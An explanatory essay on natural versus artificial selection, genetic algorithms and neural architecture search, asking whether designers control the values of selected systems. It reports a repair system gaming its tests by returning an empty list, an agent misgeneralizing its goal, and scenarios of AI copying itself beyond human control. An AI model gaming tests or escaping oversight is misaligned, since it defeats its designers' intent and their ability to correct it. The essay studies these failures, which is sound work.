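# Artificial selection in software and natural selection in biology: how they differ, and whether designers control the values that get selected

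## Selection in nature, on farms and in software

In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more descendants than others become more common in a population, without anyone choosing which individuals reproduce. In artificial selection, people choose which individuals reproduce, either directly or by setting a test and using its results. Farmers have bred animals and plants this way for thousands of years, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* by discussing breeders before he turned to nature. In the twentieth century, programmers adopted the same procedure. An evolutionary algorithm scores a set of candidate solutions to a problem, copies the ones that score well, alters the copies and repeats the process. Neural architecture search automates the search for good structures for neural networks, the webs of simple computing units behind most current AI systems, and sometimes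 uses an evolutionary algorithm.

In software, the people who write the test decide which systems the computer copies, whereas nobody decides which wild animals reproduce. Writing the test doesn't necessarily let people decide what the copied systems will be like.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most widely cited short statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

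1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their bodies, their functioning or their behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability: parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. A leaflet from the University of Cape Town illustrates them with green and brown beetles. Birds eat the green ones more often, so fewer green beetles live to breed. Brown beetles have brown young, so the next generation contains more brown beetles than the last, although the birds did not intend to change the beetles' colour.

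A little arithmetic shows how fast this can go. Suppose that half the beetles are brown to begin with, that a brown beetle leaves on average one and a half times as many offspring as a green one, and that offspring always have their parent's colour. Write $p_t$ for the brown share after $t$ generations and $w$ for the advantage, here 1.5. Then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = w^t \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and brown beetles make up 60% of the population after one generation, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Real advantages can be larger. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, and calculates that the weaker type would drop to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed the trend. The number of descendants that a variant in fact leaves is its realised fitness, and $w$ is simply the ratio of two realised fitnesses.

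Genetic drift, or change by chance, can look like selection. In an example from the University of Minnesota's *Mechanisms of Evolution*, someone happens to step on several green beetles. Brown beetles then become more common, although colour did not affect which beetles were killed.

Lewontin's third condition also needs a small correction. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if tall and short individuals reproduce equally from then on. Offspring only need to resemble their parents in the trait, and Lewontin later reworded the condition along those lines.

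### Genotype, phenotype, mutation, recombination, generation

LibreTexts' *Evolution Mechanisms and Evidence* defines a gene as a segment of a chromosome that codes for a specific protein. Alleles are alternative forms of the same gene. An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that makeup in a given environment. Birds respond to a beetle's colour, which is part of its phenotype, but the beetle passes on its genes. Selection works only because genotype and phenotype correspond often enough.

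New variants arise mainly through mutation and recombination. A mutation is a change in the genetic material. Some mutations come from copying errors, which are unintended differences between a copy and its original. Recombination reshuffles existing genes into new combinations when two parents reproduce.

A generation is one round of reproduction. Godfrey-Smith notes that the word fits annual plants and many insects literally, but is a simplification for most other organisms. In a human population, for example, births and deaths overlap all the time. Fitness therefore depends on how soon organisms reproduce as well as how many offspring they have. He imagines two types of organism that both split into exactly two offspring, type A after one day and type B after two. Both have the same number of offspring per individual, but A takes over because it multiplies by 2 each day and B only by $\sqrt{2}$.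 Lewontin uses a similar example to show that a variant can spread without taking resources from its rivals. When two strains of bacteria have more nutrient broth than they can use, the strain that divides sooner still gains share.

### Laying hens

Breeders have greatly increased the number of eggs a hen lays. The farm hen descends mainly from the red junglefowl of South East Asia, which according to *Genetics of adaptation in modern chicken* usually lays a single clutch of five to nine eggs a year, compared with about 300 eggs for most commercial layers. Other estimates for the wild bird range from four to six eggs, in *Keel bone fractures are more prevalent in White Leghorn hens*, to ten to fifteen, in *Comparison of keel bone traits, eggshell production, and physiological parameters*. Breeders achieved this increase by selecting strongly for egg production in purebred lines over several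 tens of generations and then crossing the lines.

Breeding for eggs probably does not explain the whole gap, since wild and farm birds also live and eat differently. Sumatra chickens, an ornamental type that nobody has selected for laying, are perhaps a fairer baseline. They can lay up to 130 eggs a year, still far fewer than the 320 or more of a current commercial hybrid. Breeders who selected for growth produced a quite different bird from the same ancestor. Modern meat chickens reach 4 to 5 kg, while an adult male junglefowl weighs about 1 kg.

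Lewontin's conditions apply to farmed hens as well as to the beetles. Hens differ in how much they lay, the breeder lets the better layers have chicks, and daughters take after their parents. The breeder controls which birds reproduce, but reproduction and inheritance depend on the chickens' own biology. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) therefore describes livestock breeding as artificial selection combined with natural reproduction.

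### A loop for breeding programs

In software people can take over the reproduction as well. Take a short program that should put a list of numbers in order and sometimes gets it wrong. A programmer writes a set of tests, makes a few dozen variants of the program and runs this loop:

1. Score. Run every variant on the tests and record how many it passes. The rule that turns a run into a score is the fitness function.
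2. Select. Pick parents from among the variants, with better odds for higher scores.
3. Copy. Duplicate the text of each parent.
4. Change. Alter the copies, either by editing a single parent (mutation) or by combining pieces of two or more (recombination). Whatever procedure does this is the variation operator.

The altered copies join the population, low scorers drop out, and the loop starts again at the scoring step. Each pass through the loop is a generation, and the loop stops when a variant reaches the target score or time runs out. The program's text corresponds to the genotype, and its behavior when run corresponds to the phenotype.

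*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a real system of this kind, GenProg, which repairs faulty programs. The more tests a variant passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

In newer systems, a large language model, an AI that writes text and code, makes the changes. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop common to all of them. The system stores programs and chooses parents from among them, usually favouring high scores. The model then writes new programs from the parents, and a method supplied by the user scores them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one such system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. For instance, a program might have to build a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no triangles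 or four-sided loops. Its score is the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. The model edits a parent program deliberately, based on how that program works and any expert advice from the user, rather than flipping characters at random. The rest of the loop is the same as in older systems.

### What the conditions leave open

Lewontin's three conditions do not specify where variation comes from or who, if anyone, does the selecting. In the beetle formula, the birds affect the result only through the number $w$. A breeder's egg count or a programmer's tests could produce the same number, and therefore the same curve. Lewontin stressed that he had specified neither a mechanism of inheritance nor a reason why some variants reproduce more. His examples include bare molecules. Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA copy itself in a test tube, and occasional copying mistakes produced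 mutants. The original RNA and a mutant resistant to a substance that hinders copying both doubled every minute without the substance, but when it was present the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

A few authors require variation to be random. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because he thinks selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

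The distinction between natural and artificial selection matters a great deal, however, for predicting what sort of creature will result. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use dogs to make this argument. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs and others that are aggressive. Lewontin's conditions of variation, differential fitness and heritability held in both cases, and the outcome depended on what the breeders wanted. So someone who knows only that a population meets these conditions can predict that it will change, but knows very little about the direction.

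Selection can happen on a computer without anyone doing the selecting. Lehman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of digital evolution. In engineering work, a researcher decides what to select for by writing a fitness function, much as a horse breeder does by picking the fastest horses. The other kind has no fitness function. Small self-copying programs compete for processor time or memory, and those that get enough leave copies. By the definitions above, this is natural selection, even though people built the machine it runs on.

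### Intention, fitness function and value

When people speak of "the values that get selected" they may mean any of three things.

The phrase "values that get selected" may refer to what the designer wants from the selected system, what the fitness function measures, or the values of the resulting system. In the last sense, a value is a lasting disposition to pursue some outcomes and avoid others, and it need not involve feelings or conscious wishes. Similarly, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally.

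Researchers at the AI company DeepMind draw nearly the same distinction. According to Analytics India Magazine, they separate the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). A disposition is slightly broader than behaviour because it also covers what the system would do in situations that have not come up yet.

Natural selection among beetles produces traits that nobody intended, and according to *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), nature contains no objective function that evaluates fitness. On a farm, the breeder's goal, the measurements used for selection and the resulting traits can all differ. A breeder may want a healthy, profitable flock, measure eggs and feed, and get hens with a temperament that no one recorded.

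A fitness function can easily differ from what its designers intend, because intentions are hard to write down. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that designers can state some tasks precisely, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of pictures, but that many others have nuances that are hard to express in exact mathematical language. Even a test for sorting numbers can be flawed. When MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. Lehman and colleagues recount that the "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. This is what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) terms specification gaming, which arises when designers use a flawed specification. Once the researchers saw the problem, they changed the fitness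 function or ruled out certain behaviours, and GenProg then produced working repairs.

An agent can learn to value something other than what its fitness function rewards, even when the fitness function is right. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world, where it gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point each time it touched a monster. Shields earned no points but protected the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so an agent that collected shields only when there were monsters would have scored about the same as one that always collected them. When the researchers ran the trained agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It did this more than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes,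 which had encountered worlds without monsters, did not have the problem. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization.

That agent learned from rewards during its own training and did not descend from a line of scored parents. But the problem also applies to breeding, since it requires only selection by score and two candidates that score the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both failures can occur together, with designers specifying the wrong goal and the system then generalising badly even from that goal.

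Software designers have nearly complete control over the fitness function. Eiben and colleagues regard the computer as the only setting so far where people can design and run every component of an evolutionary process, which no animal breeder could do. It is less clear whether this gives designers control over the values of the systems they select. Obedient dogs are some evidence that choosing what reproduces can shape a disposition. The shield collector is evidence that a correct score may not be enough, but longer training corrected its behaviour, which suggests that control over values depends on conditions that designers can partly arrange.

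## What makes selection artificial

Whether selection is artificial or natural depends on whether people decide what reproduces. They can pick which animals breed without planning to change the breed. They can also change which organisms survive without choosing among them.

### Methodical, unconscious and natural selection

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin divided selection by people into two kinds. In one, methodical selection, a breeder works towards a standard set in advance. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, men graded merino sheep for a living. They put each sheep on a table to study and mark it three times, months apart, and kept only the very best for breeding.

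In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from their best animals without intending to change the breed. Two English breeders, Buckley and Burgess, each bred Leicester sheep from the same original flock for more than fifty years without adding outside stock. Neither wanted a new strain, but the two flocks came to look like different varieties. Darwin thought the fantail pigeon began similarly, with someone who preferred a bird with a slightly larger tail and had no idea what its descendants would become.

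Darwin's third kind of selection is natural selection, which also continues among farm animals. Where owners leave their animals to find their own food for part of the year, some cope with the local conditions better than others. Darwin suggested that a single species kept in two very different countries could split into two sub-breeds this way.

Darwin also wrote in *The Origin of Species* that people select for their own good, and nature only for the good of the organism. The organism's good has to mean success in leaving descendants, since natural selection has no aims. Darwin mentions hens called "everlasting layers", which never want to sit on their eggs. That suits a farmer who sells eggs, but a wild hen like that would hatch no chicks. People can also select only on what they can see, whereas natural selection acts on internal organs and constitution as well. Darwin used this to explain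 why domestic breeds differ greatly on the outside but little on the inside.

Methodical and unconscious selection both count as artificial here because a person picks the parents in both, but they differ in how much of the result that person foresees. A full description of a case therefore has to include the chooser's foresight, as well as who chooses and by what criterion.

### Domestication and ferality

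According to Boudry and Friederich, the usual criterion of domestication is control of reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which of its members breed, and so which genes can reach the next generation. It goes feral if it escapes that control and breeds on its own again. A population can be domesticated or feral to different degrees.

Boudry and Friederich apply the same words to software, classing AI systems as domesticated so far because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. A system that copied itself without supervision, as computer viruses do, would be feral, and natural selection could begin to act on it if the copies also varied. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios,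 in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

A domesticated system, in this sense, can still be dangerous. AI systems that an army selects for how well they kill would be domesticated, as is the American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes endangers its owner. Selection also doesn't always become blind when systems escape human control. Boudry and Friederich point out that an intelligent system might plan its own successors by explicit criteria. That selection would fit neither definition, because the system would be choosing instead of people.

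Biologists disagree about whether human control belongs in the definition of domestication. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) criticise a rival proposal by Lord and colleagues, but both groups reject definitions based on human control or usefulness. Lord and colleagues treat domestication as evolution that results from the interaction between humans and another species, and they place populations on a spectrum according to how much they depend on human surroundings. Under this scheme, cats count as domestic but horses do not, because some herds sustain themselves without people. Broiler chickens that cannot breed without human help fall beyond the most dependent end of the spectrum.

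Spengler and Oliveira prefer to judge domestication by how an organism differs from its wild ancestors. Lord and colleagues consider this circular, since researchers must already know which populations are domestic before they can list domestic traits. Spengler and Oliveira answer that archaeologists routinely compare domesticated plants and animals with their ancestors, and that the dependence test has odd results of its own. For example, when Spengler was growing up in upstate New York, he often saw cats living deep in the forest. Conservation has since brought back the coyotes, and feral cats are now rarely seen there. By the dependence test, protecting wildlife has made the cats more domesticated. Critics say that looking only at the organism practically abolishes the difference between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people, and Spengler and Oliveira largely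 agree.

Control of reproduction remains the most useful criterion for deciding whether selection is artificial. The other two criteria describe what a population has become or what it needs, and either condition could arise whether or not anyone chose the parents. However, control is not quite the same as selection, because a farmer who pairs hens by drawing lots controls their reproduction completely without selecting anything.

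### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's three conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree. In a 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith therefore places evolving populations in an abstract space with several dimensions. Clear cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one region of this space and marginal cases lie further out. Boudry and Friederich describe the dimensions roughly as follows:

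- Fidelity and variation. Copies must resemble their originals closely, but some must differ. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply at different rates without producing new variants.
- Reproductive specialisation. In most animals only the germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, pass genes to offspring, and the rest of the body does not. Slime moulds lack this clear division.
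- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. Imagine a map on which each point is a possible genotype and the height of the ground is its fitness. On smooth ground a small genetic change alters fitness only a little, so a population can climb step by step. On rugged ground the same small change may lead off a cliff.
- Intrinsic causes of success. Individuals should do well because of their own characteristics. Beetles that die because someone steps on them score low here.
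- Clear reproduction. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one of them has had offspring.

Boudry and Friederich add further dimensions that matter for technology. Animals inherit mostly from one or two parents, which gives a branching family tree. Bacteria often pass genes between lineages, and companies borrow from their competitors, so branches can join as well as split. The more AI developers share improvements, the less sense it makes to speak of separate lineages competing. Biological populations also change mostly by small genetic steps, while engineers can replace a whole design at once. Above all, Boudry and Friederich emphasise how far intelligent agents direct the process. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this framework to describe the "de-Darwinizing" of human culture, in which people began to design, with planning and understanding, what had earlier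 developed through unreflective copying.

Artificial selection can be close to the clear cases on every dimension except direction. Laying hens have germ cells, accurate inheritance and definite parents, just as junglefowl do. AlphaEvolve, the program-writing system described earlier, is further from the clear cases because a language model also rewrites the candidates deliberately and may change a lot at once.

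### Directing variation and directing selection

Boudry and Friederich argue that intelligence can enter the process at two points. Someone can design the changes or choose which changed versions reproduce. Either can happen without the other.

| | Nobody chooses what reproduces | People or their test choose |
|---|---|---|
| Changes arise without design | Green and brown beetles | Laying hens; a genetic algorithm with random mutation |
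| Someone designs the changes | Rival computer viruses that programmers write and release | AlphaEvolve; aircraft |

Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of what reproduces the more important of the two. Even if every change is random, an intelligent selector decides what the population is selected for, as dog breeders did.

The formula for the beetles also shows what can happen in the opposite case, where people design the variants carefully and then stop choosing among them. Suppose engineers write 100 programs, of which 99 are obedient and one, through an oversight, gets itself copied 1.5 times as often as the rest. The ratio of faulty to obedient programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by half in each generation. Faulty programs make up a majority after 12 generations and 97% of the population after 20. If someone had been inspecting the programs and deciding which to copy, they could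 have deleted the faulty one at the start.

But a selector can only choose among the variants that exist. Darwin remarked that nobody would try to breed a fantail before seeing a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail. If designers could guarantee that a dangerous variant never arose, they would not need to select against it. Selection matters more than variation only while the available variants include both wanted and unwanted ones. The 100 programs met that condition because of a single mistake, so it is easy to meet.

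### Does the distinction matter?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith, who dismisses the distinction within biology, but he himself argues that those who nominally choose which AI systems to build must often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competition more than their wishes. On that view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Some biologists doubt the distinction for different reasons, and Spengler and Oliveira sympathise with the complaint that it is a false dichotomy.

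Boudry and Friederich reply that whether breeding counts as natural selection is a matter of definition, but that the definition cannot change halfway through an argument. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which any breeding programme also meets. He then predicts selfish AI systems based on what blind selection tends to produce. But many dog breeders kill dogs that are aggressive towards people, or keep them from breeding, so aggression lowers fitness among the dogs they breed.

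This reply answers the argument that rests on Lewontin's conditions alone, but not the point about competition. A chicken breeder who would go bankrupt without selecting the hens that lay the most eggs is certainly choosing, but someone who knew the price of eggs could predict the choice without knowing what the breeder wants. If AI companies have equally little freedom, calling their selection artificial will not help much, but if they have more, their preferences become worth knowing.

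A selector need not understand how the selected trait works. Breeders got results for thousands of years before anyone knew about DNA. They also got unexpected results, such as the potato varieties Boudry and Friederich mention, which turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Today's AI developers likewise understand little of what happens inside their systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes the systems harder to control, but deny that it makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

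### Hard cases

Boudry and Friederich note that the domestication of house cats is often considered incomplete because the vast majority choose their own mates. Whether one of these cats leaves kittens depends on its health, its rivals and the tolerance of the people nearby. No one chooses which of them breed or looks ahead to what cats will become. A breeder of pedigree cats, however, picks both parents with a show standard in mind, which is methodical selection. "Natural" and "artificial" therefore describe what is happening to a particular population, and one species can include populations of both kinds.

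*The Death of Natural Selection*, a guest blog post in Scientific American, notes that Wikipedia gives antibiotic resistance in bacteria as an example of natural selection, even though people made and administered the drugs. The post quotes a definition from the National Center for Science Education under which selection is artificial if humans impose it, which would arguably make resistance artificial. The post suggests going by intention instead, since people intended to produce the Chihuahua but not resistant bacteria. Resistance would then count as natural selection, but so would Darwin's unconscious selection, in which a person picks the parents.

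It is better to distinguish artificial from natural selection by who chooses. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic hopes to kill all the harmful bacteria and does not compare one bacterium with another. The drug is part of the bacteria's environment, and they are selected by whether they survive it. The doctor may foresee resistance without wanting it. This is natural selection in an environment that people have changed. A microbiologist who grows bacteria on plates containing the same drug to keep the survivors is practising artificial selection, because she is using the drug as a test.

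Plant growers have long pulled up "rogues", their name in *The Origin of Species* for plants that deviate from a variety's proper standard. Among crop plants, this is straightforward artificial selection. But a farmer who weeds by eye applies much the same standard to the weeds, so those that look most like the crop are the most likely to survive and set seed. Over many generations, some weeds have come to resemble the crop closely. A well-known example is a barnyard grass that is hard to tell from rice in the paddy. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

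The farmer is the selector, the criterion is resemblance to the crop, and the farmer does not foresee the effect on the weeds. By Darwin's test of who benefits, the selection would be natural, because the resemblance helps the weed and harms the farmer. By the definition used here it is artificial, because a person looks at the plants and decides which ones to pull. The second classification is more useful for judging control. The farmer has complete control over the test and applies it plant by plant, but he still produces a trait he does not want, because a test that people set favours whatever passes it, including things they are trying to get rid of.

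A programmer can write a fitness function, start a genetic algorithm in the evening and go home. By morning, the computer has scored, copied and altered many generations of programs that no one has looked at. The fitness function selected programs by their scores, and the programmer's foresight was limited to what she had thought of the evening before. She may find a result like GenProg's sorting program, which returned an empty list.

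The selection is still artificial because people wrote the rule that determined what the computer copied. Judges at Victorian poultry shows similarly influenced birds they did not breed themselves. Darwin recorded that after the judges ordered Spanish cocks to have upright combs, all the good birds had them within four or five years.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set by training that largely determine what the model does. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and pass on the altered version. When thousands of users do this, they are the selectors. One wants a model that writes good code, another wants one that runs on a cheap laptop, and a third wants one that refuses fewer requests. Each may foresee fairly accurately how a model will serve their own purpose, but perhaps nobody is considering what the whole population of models will be like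 after ten rounds of copying and alteration.

This is close to Darwin's unconscious selection, in which thousands of owners each keep the best dog they can get. It is artificial because people choose every copy, but the original developer no longer does the choosing, and the users do not share a standard. Boudry and Friederich concede a similar point about markets, where collective action can produce results that no participant intended. Buckley and Burgess accidentally produced two kinds of sheep with only two flocks, and they could not copy each other's animals overnight, as users can with software.

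## How evolutionary algorithms and neural architecture search work

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores candidates, selects some of them, and copies those with changes. Its programmer has to decide what a candidate inherits, how the computer picks parents, and which candidates it deletes to make room for new ones. Researchers in Michigan, Berlin and California made these decisions differently, and their methods became known as genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and genetic programming.

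### Genetic algorithms

John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan and described them in his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. In the basic version, each candidate inherits a string of 0s and 1s. The computer picks parents at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its score, and their children replace the whole previous generation.

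Suppose a machine has six switches and runs best with all of them on. A string of six bits represents each combination of settings, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the fitness function counts the 1s. The starting strings are 101000, 011010, 000100 and 110010, which score 2, 3, 1 and 3. The algorithm draws parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its score. The scores add up to 9, so on each draw 101000 has a 2/9 chance of becoming a parent, 000100 has a 1/9 chance, and the other two have a 3/9 chance each.

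Suppose the four draws yield 011010, 110010, 101000 and then 011010 again. The computer pairs them in that order. For each pair, it cuts both strings at the same random place and swaps the ends. It then flips each bit with a small probability. In this example, only one bit flips in two generations. The second pair produces 011000, and its last bit flips to give 011001.

| Generation | Parents | Cut after | Children | Scores |
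|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011010 and 110010 | bit 1 | 010010 and 111010 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 101000 and 011010 | bit 3 | 101010 and 011001 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 111010 and 011001 | bit 5 | 111011 and 011000 | 5 and 2 |
| 2 | 111010 and 101010 | bit 2 | 111010 and 101010 | 4 and 3 |

The average score rises from 2.25 to 3 and then to 3.5, and the best score rises from 3 to 5, but all four strings now have 0 as their fourth bit. Only 000100 had a 1 there, and it had a 62% chance of not being picked in any of the four draws. Recombination cannot bring that 1 back, because it only rearranges what the parents have. The population will not reach 111111 until a mutation flips the fourth bit.

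Good strings can also disappear by chance, because the children replace all the parents. Many programmers therefore copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism.

### Evolution strategies and genetic programming

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were engineering students in Berlin in the 1960s who wanted to find shapes with low drag. In their method, the evolution strategy, a candidate inherits a list of numbers, such as the angles of a hinged plate in a wind tunnel. In the earliest version, the experimenter made one child from one parent by adding a small random amount to each number, tested the child and kept whichever of the two did better.

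Later versions have several parents, each equally likely to reproduce whatever its score. Selection happens after reproduction, when the computer keeps some candidates and deletes the rest. With 15 parents and 100 children, for example, it may keep the best 15 children and delete every parent, or keep the best 15 of all 115. A child can also inherit the typical size of its random changes, so large changes disappear when they stop helping.

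John Koza developed genetic programming at Stanford from the late 1980s. A candidate inherits a program, stored as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Recombination swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another. For instance, swapping x × x in (x × x) + 1 with x − 3 in (x − 3) × 2 gives (x − 3) + 1 and (x × x) × 2. Both children still run, although they may be useless. Koza usually chose parents with probability proportional to their scores and replaced each generation with the next, copying some programs into it unchanged.

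Before a run, the user of Koza's system had to list the operations, variables and constants that a program could contain, write the fitness function, and set the population size and stopping condition. If the user left multiplication off the list, the expression x × x could not appear, however long the run lasted.

Programmers don't have to follow biology in any of this. Eiben and colleagues mention recombination among more than two parents, which does not exist in nature. They also note that keeping a population at a constant size is trivial in a genetic algorithm, while experimenters who tried to evolve physical robots or bacteria would struggle to keep the population from dying out or growing out of control.

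### The parts of neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture consists of the operations it performs, their order and their connections. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides a neural architecture search method into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The search space contains every architecture the method could produce. The search strategy determines which architecture to try next, and performance estimation scores each one tried.

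*Efficient Neural Architecture Search with Performance Prediction* (2021) describes a small search space from the Google Brain research team, in which each network is a stack of identical modules called cells. A cell has at most seven points and nine connections, and each point between the input and the output performs one of three common image operations. Limits like these make the search easier, but they introduce a human bias that may rule out building blocks nobody has thought of.

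Most NAS methods have two nested loops. The outer loop chooses an architecture $A$ from the search space $\mathcal{A}$, and the inner loop trains its weights $w$. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) frames the task as

$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{val}}(A, w_A^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad w_A^{*} = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(A, w)$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ measures errors on the training data, and $L_{\text{val}}$ measures errors on validation data, which the inner loop never uses. The outer loop selects a design for a learner. Much of what the finished network does depends on the data and objective in the inner loop, so a designer who controls only the outer loop has limited influence over the network's behaviour.

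### Reinforcement learning and ageing evolution

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le started the recent wave of NAS research in 2016 with a method based on reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. A neural network called the controller writes a description of another network piece by piece. The computer builds and trains that network, measures its accuracy on validation data and uses this as the reward. It then adjusts the controller to make it more likely to write descriptions like the successful ones.

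Networks in this method have no parents, so the method does not meet Lewontin's conditions. But people still write the score that determines which kinds of network become common.

The search took an enormous amount of computation because the computer trained every candidate. Researchers measure this in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of work by a single graphics processor, the chip on which most networks train. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives 22,400 GPU-days for an early search, apparently Zoph and Le's, which would take one processor about 61 years. That search used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

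Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution instead. Their search space had two kinds of cell, with five pairs of operations in each. By simple multiplication there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ ways to fill in the two cells, though many are equivalent. The search starts with 100 random architectures, trains them and then repeats this cycle:

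1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population of 100.
2. Make the most accurate of the 25 the parent.
3. Copy its architecture with one random change, either to a connection or to an operation. In 5% of cases, leave the copy as it is.
4. Train the child from scratch and measure its accuracy on 5,000 pictures kept out of training.
5. Add the child to the population and delete the oldest network.

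Selection here strongly favors the best networks. The best of the 100 appears in about 22% of the draws and wins every time. A network in the middle of the ranking becomes the parent less than once in ten million cycles, because it wins only if the draw contains no better network.

This is called "ageing" evolution because it deletes the oldest network. Earlier versions usually deleted the worst one, so a network that had scored well by luck could stay and reproduce for the whole experiment. Ageing evolution deletes every network after 100 cycles. An architecture can last longer only through its descendants, which are trained from scratch and have to do well themselves.

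Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under the same conditions. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days. Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning, but the two reached similar accuracy by the end, and both beat random search. After the researchers enlarged the best evolved design by hand, it correctly classified 83.9% of pictures in ImageNet, a much larger collection, which was a record at the time.

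### Weight sharing and DARTS

Training thousands of networks from scratch wastes a lot of work, since many of them are nearly the same. In 2018, Pham and colleagues avoided this with a method called ENAS, which uses one large network that contains every candidate as a path through it. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights, so training one partly trains the others. The computer can then score a new candidate with a quick test instead of a full training run.

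DARTS, which Liu and colleagues introduced at about the same time, also shares weights but replaces the choice between operations with a blend. Suppose a connection could carry any of several operations. DARTS runs all of them and adds the results, giving operation $i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}$$

where each $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable number. With three operations and values of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the shares vary smoothly, the computer can calculate which small change in each $\alpha$ would reduce the validation error, just as ordinary training does for weights. It alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the shares, and finally keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest. DARTS has no parents, offspring or generations.

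In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) collected the computing times and CIFAR-10 errors for these methods and added two random searches of their own.

| Method | Search | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Ageing evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 0.5 for one search | 2.89% (best run) |
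| DARTS | Gradual adjustment with shared weights | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search | Early stopping of poor candidates | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search | Shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-B came from a different search space and computing time depends on the hardware. Still, sharing weights reduced computing time several hundredfold with a small loss of accuracy.

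Scores that take less computation are also less reliable. Li and Talwalkar took the best architectures from four searches on a language task and retrained each from scratch. One architecture that tied for second after 300 passes over the data finished last after 3,600. They argue that scores from shared weights obscure the true ranking further.

### What random search showed

A search strategy should find better networks than random search does. Earlier papers made this look easy by letting random search try only a few networks, one in the ENAS paper and 24 in the DARTS paper. Li and Talwalkar stopped training poor candidates early, which let them try more than 700 networks in about the time that DARTS needed. Their best run had an error of 2.85%, slightly better than the published result for ENAS but worse than that for DARTS.

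Random search with shared weights came closer still. On the language task, it scored 55.5 in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, while DARTS scored 55.9 when the same researchers tested it. But when they repeated the random search with different random numbers, it scored 56.5. The differences between methods were about as large as those between runs of one method.

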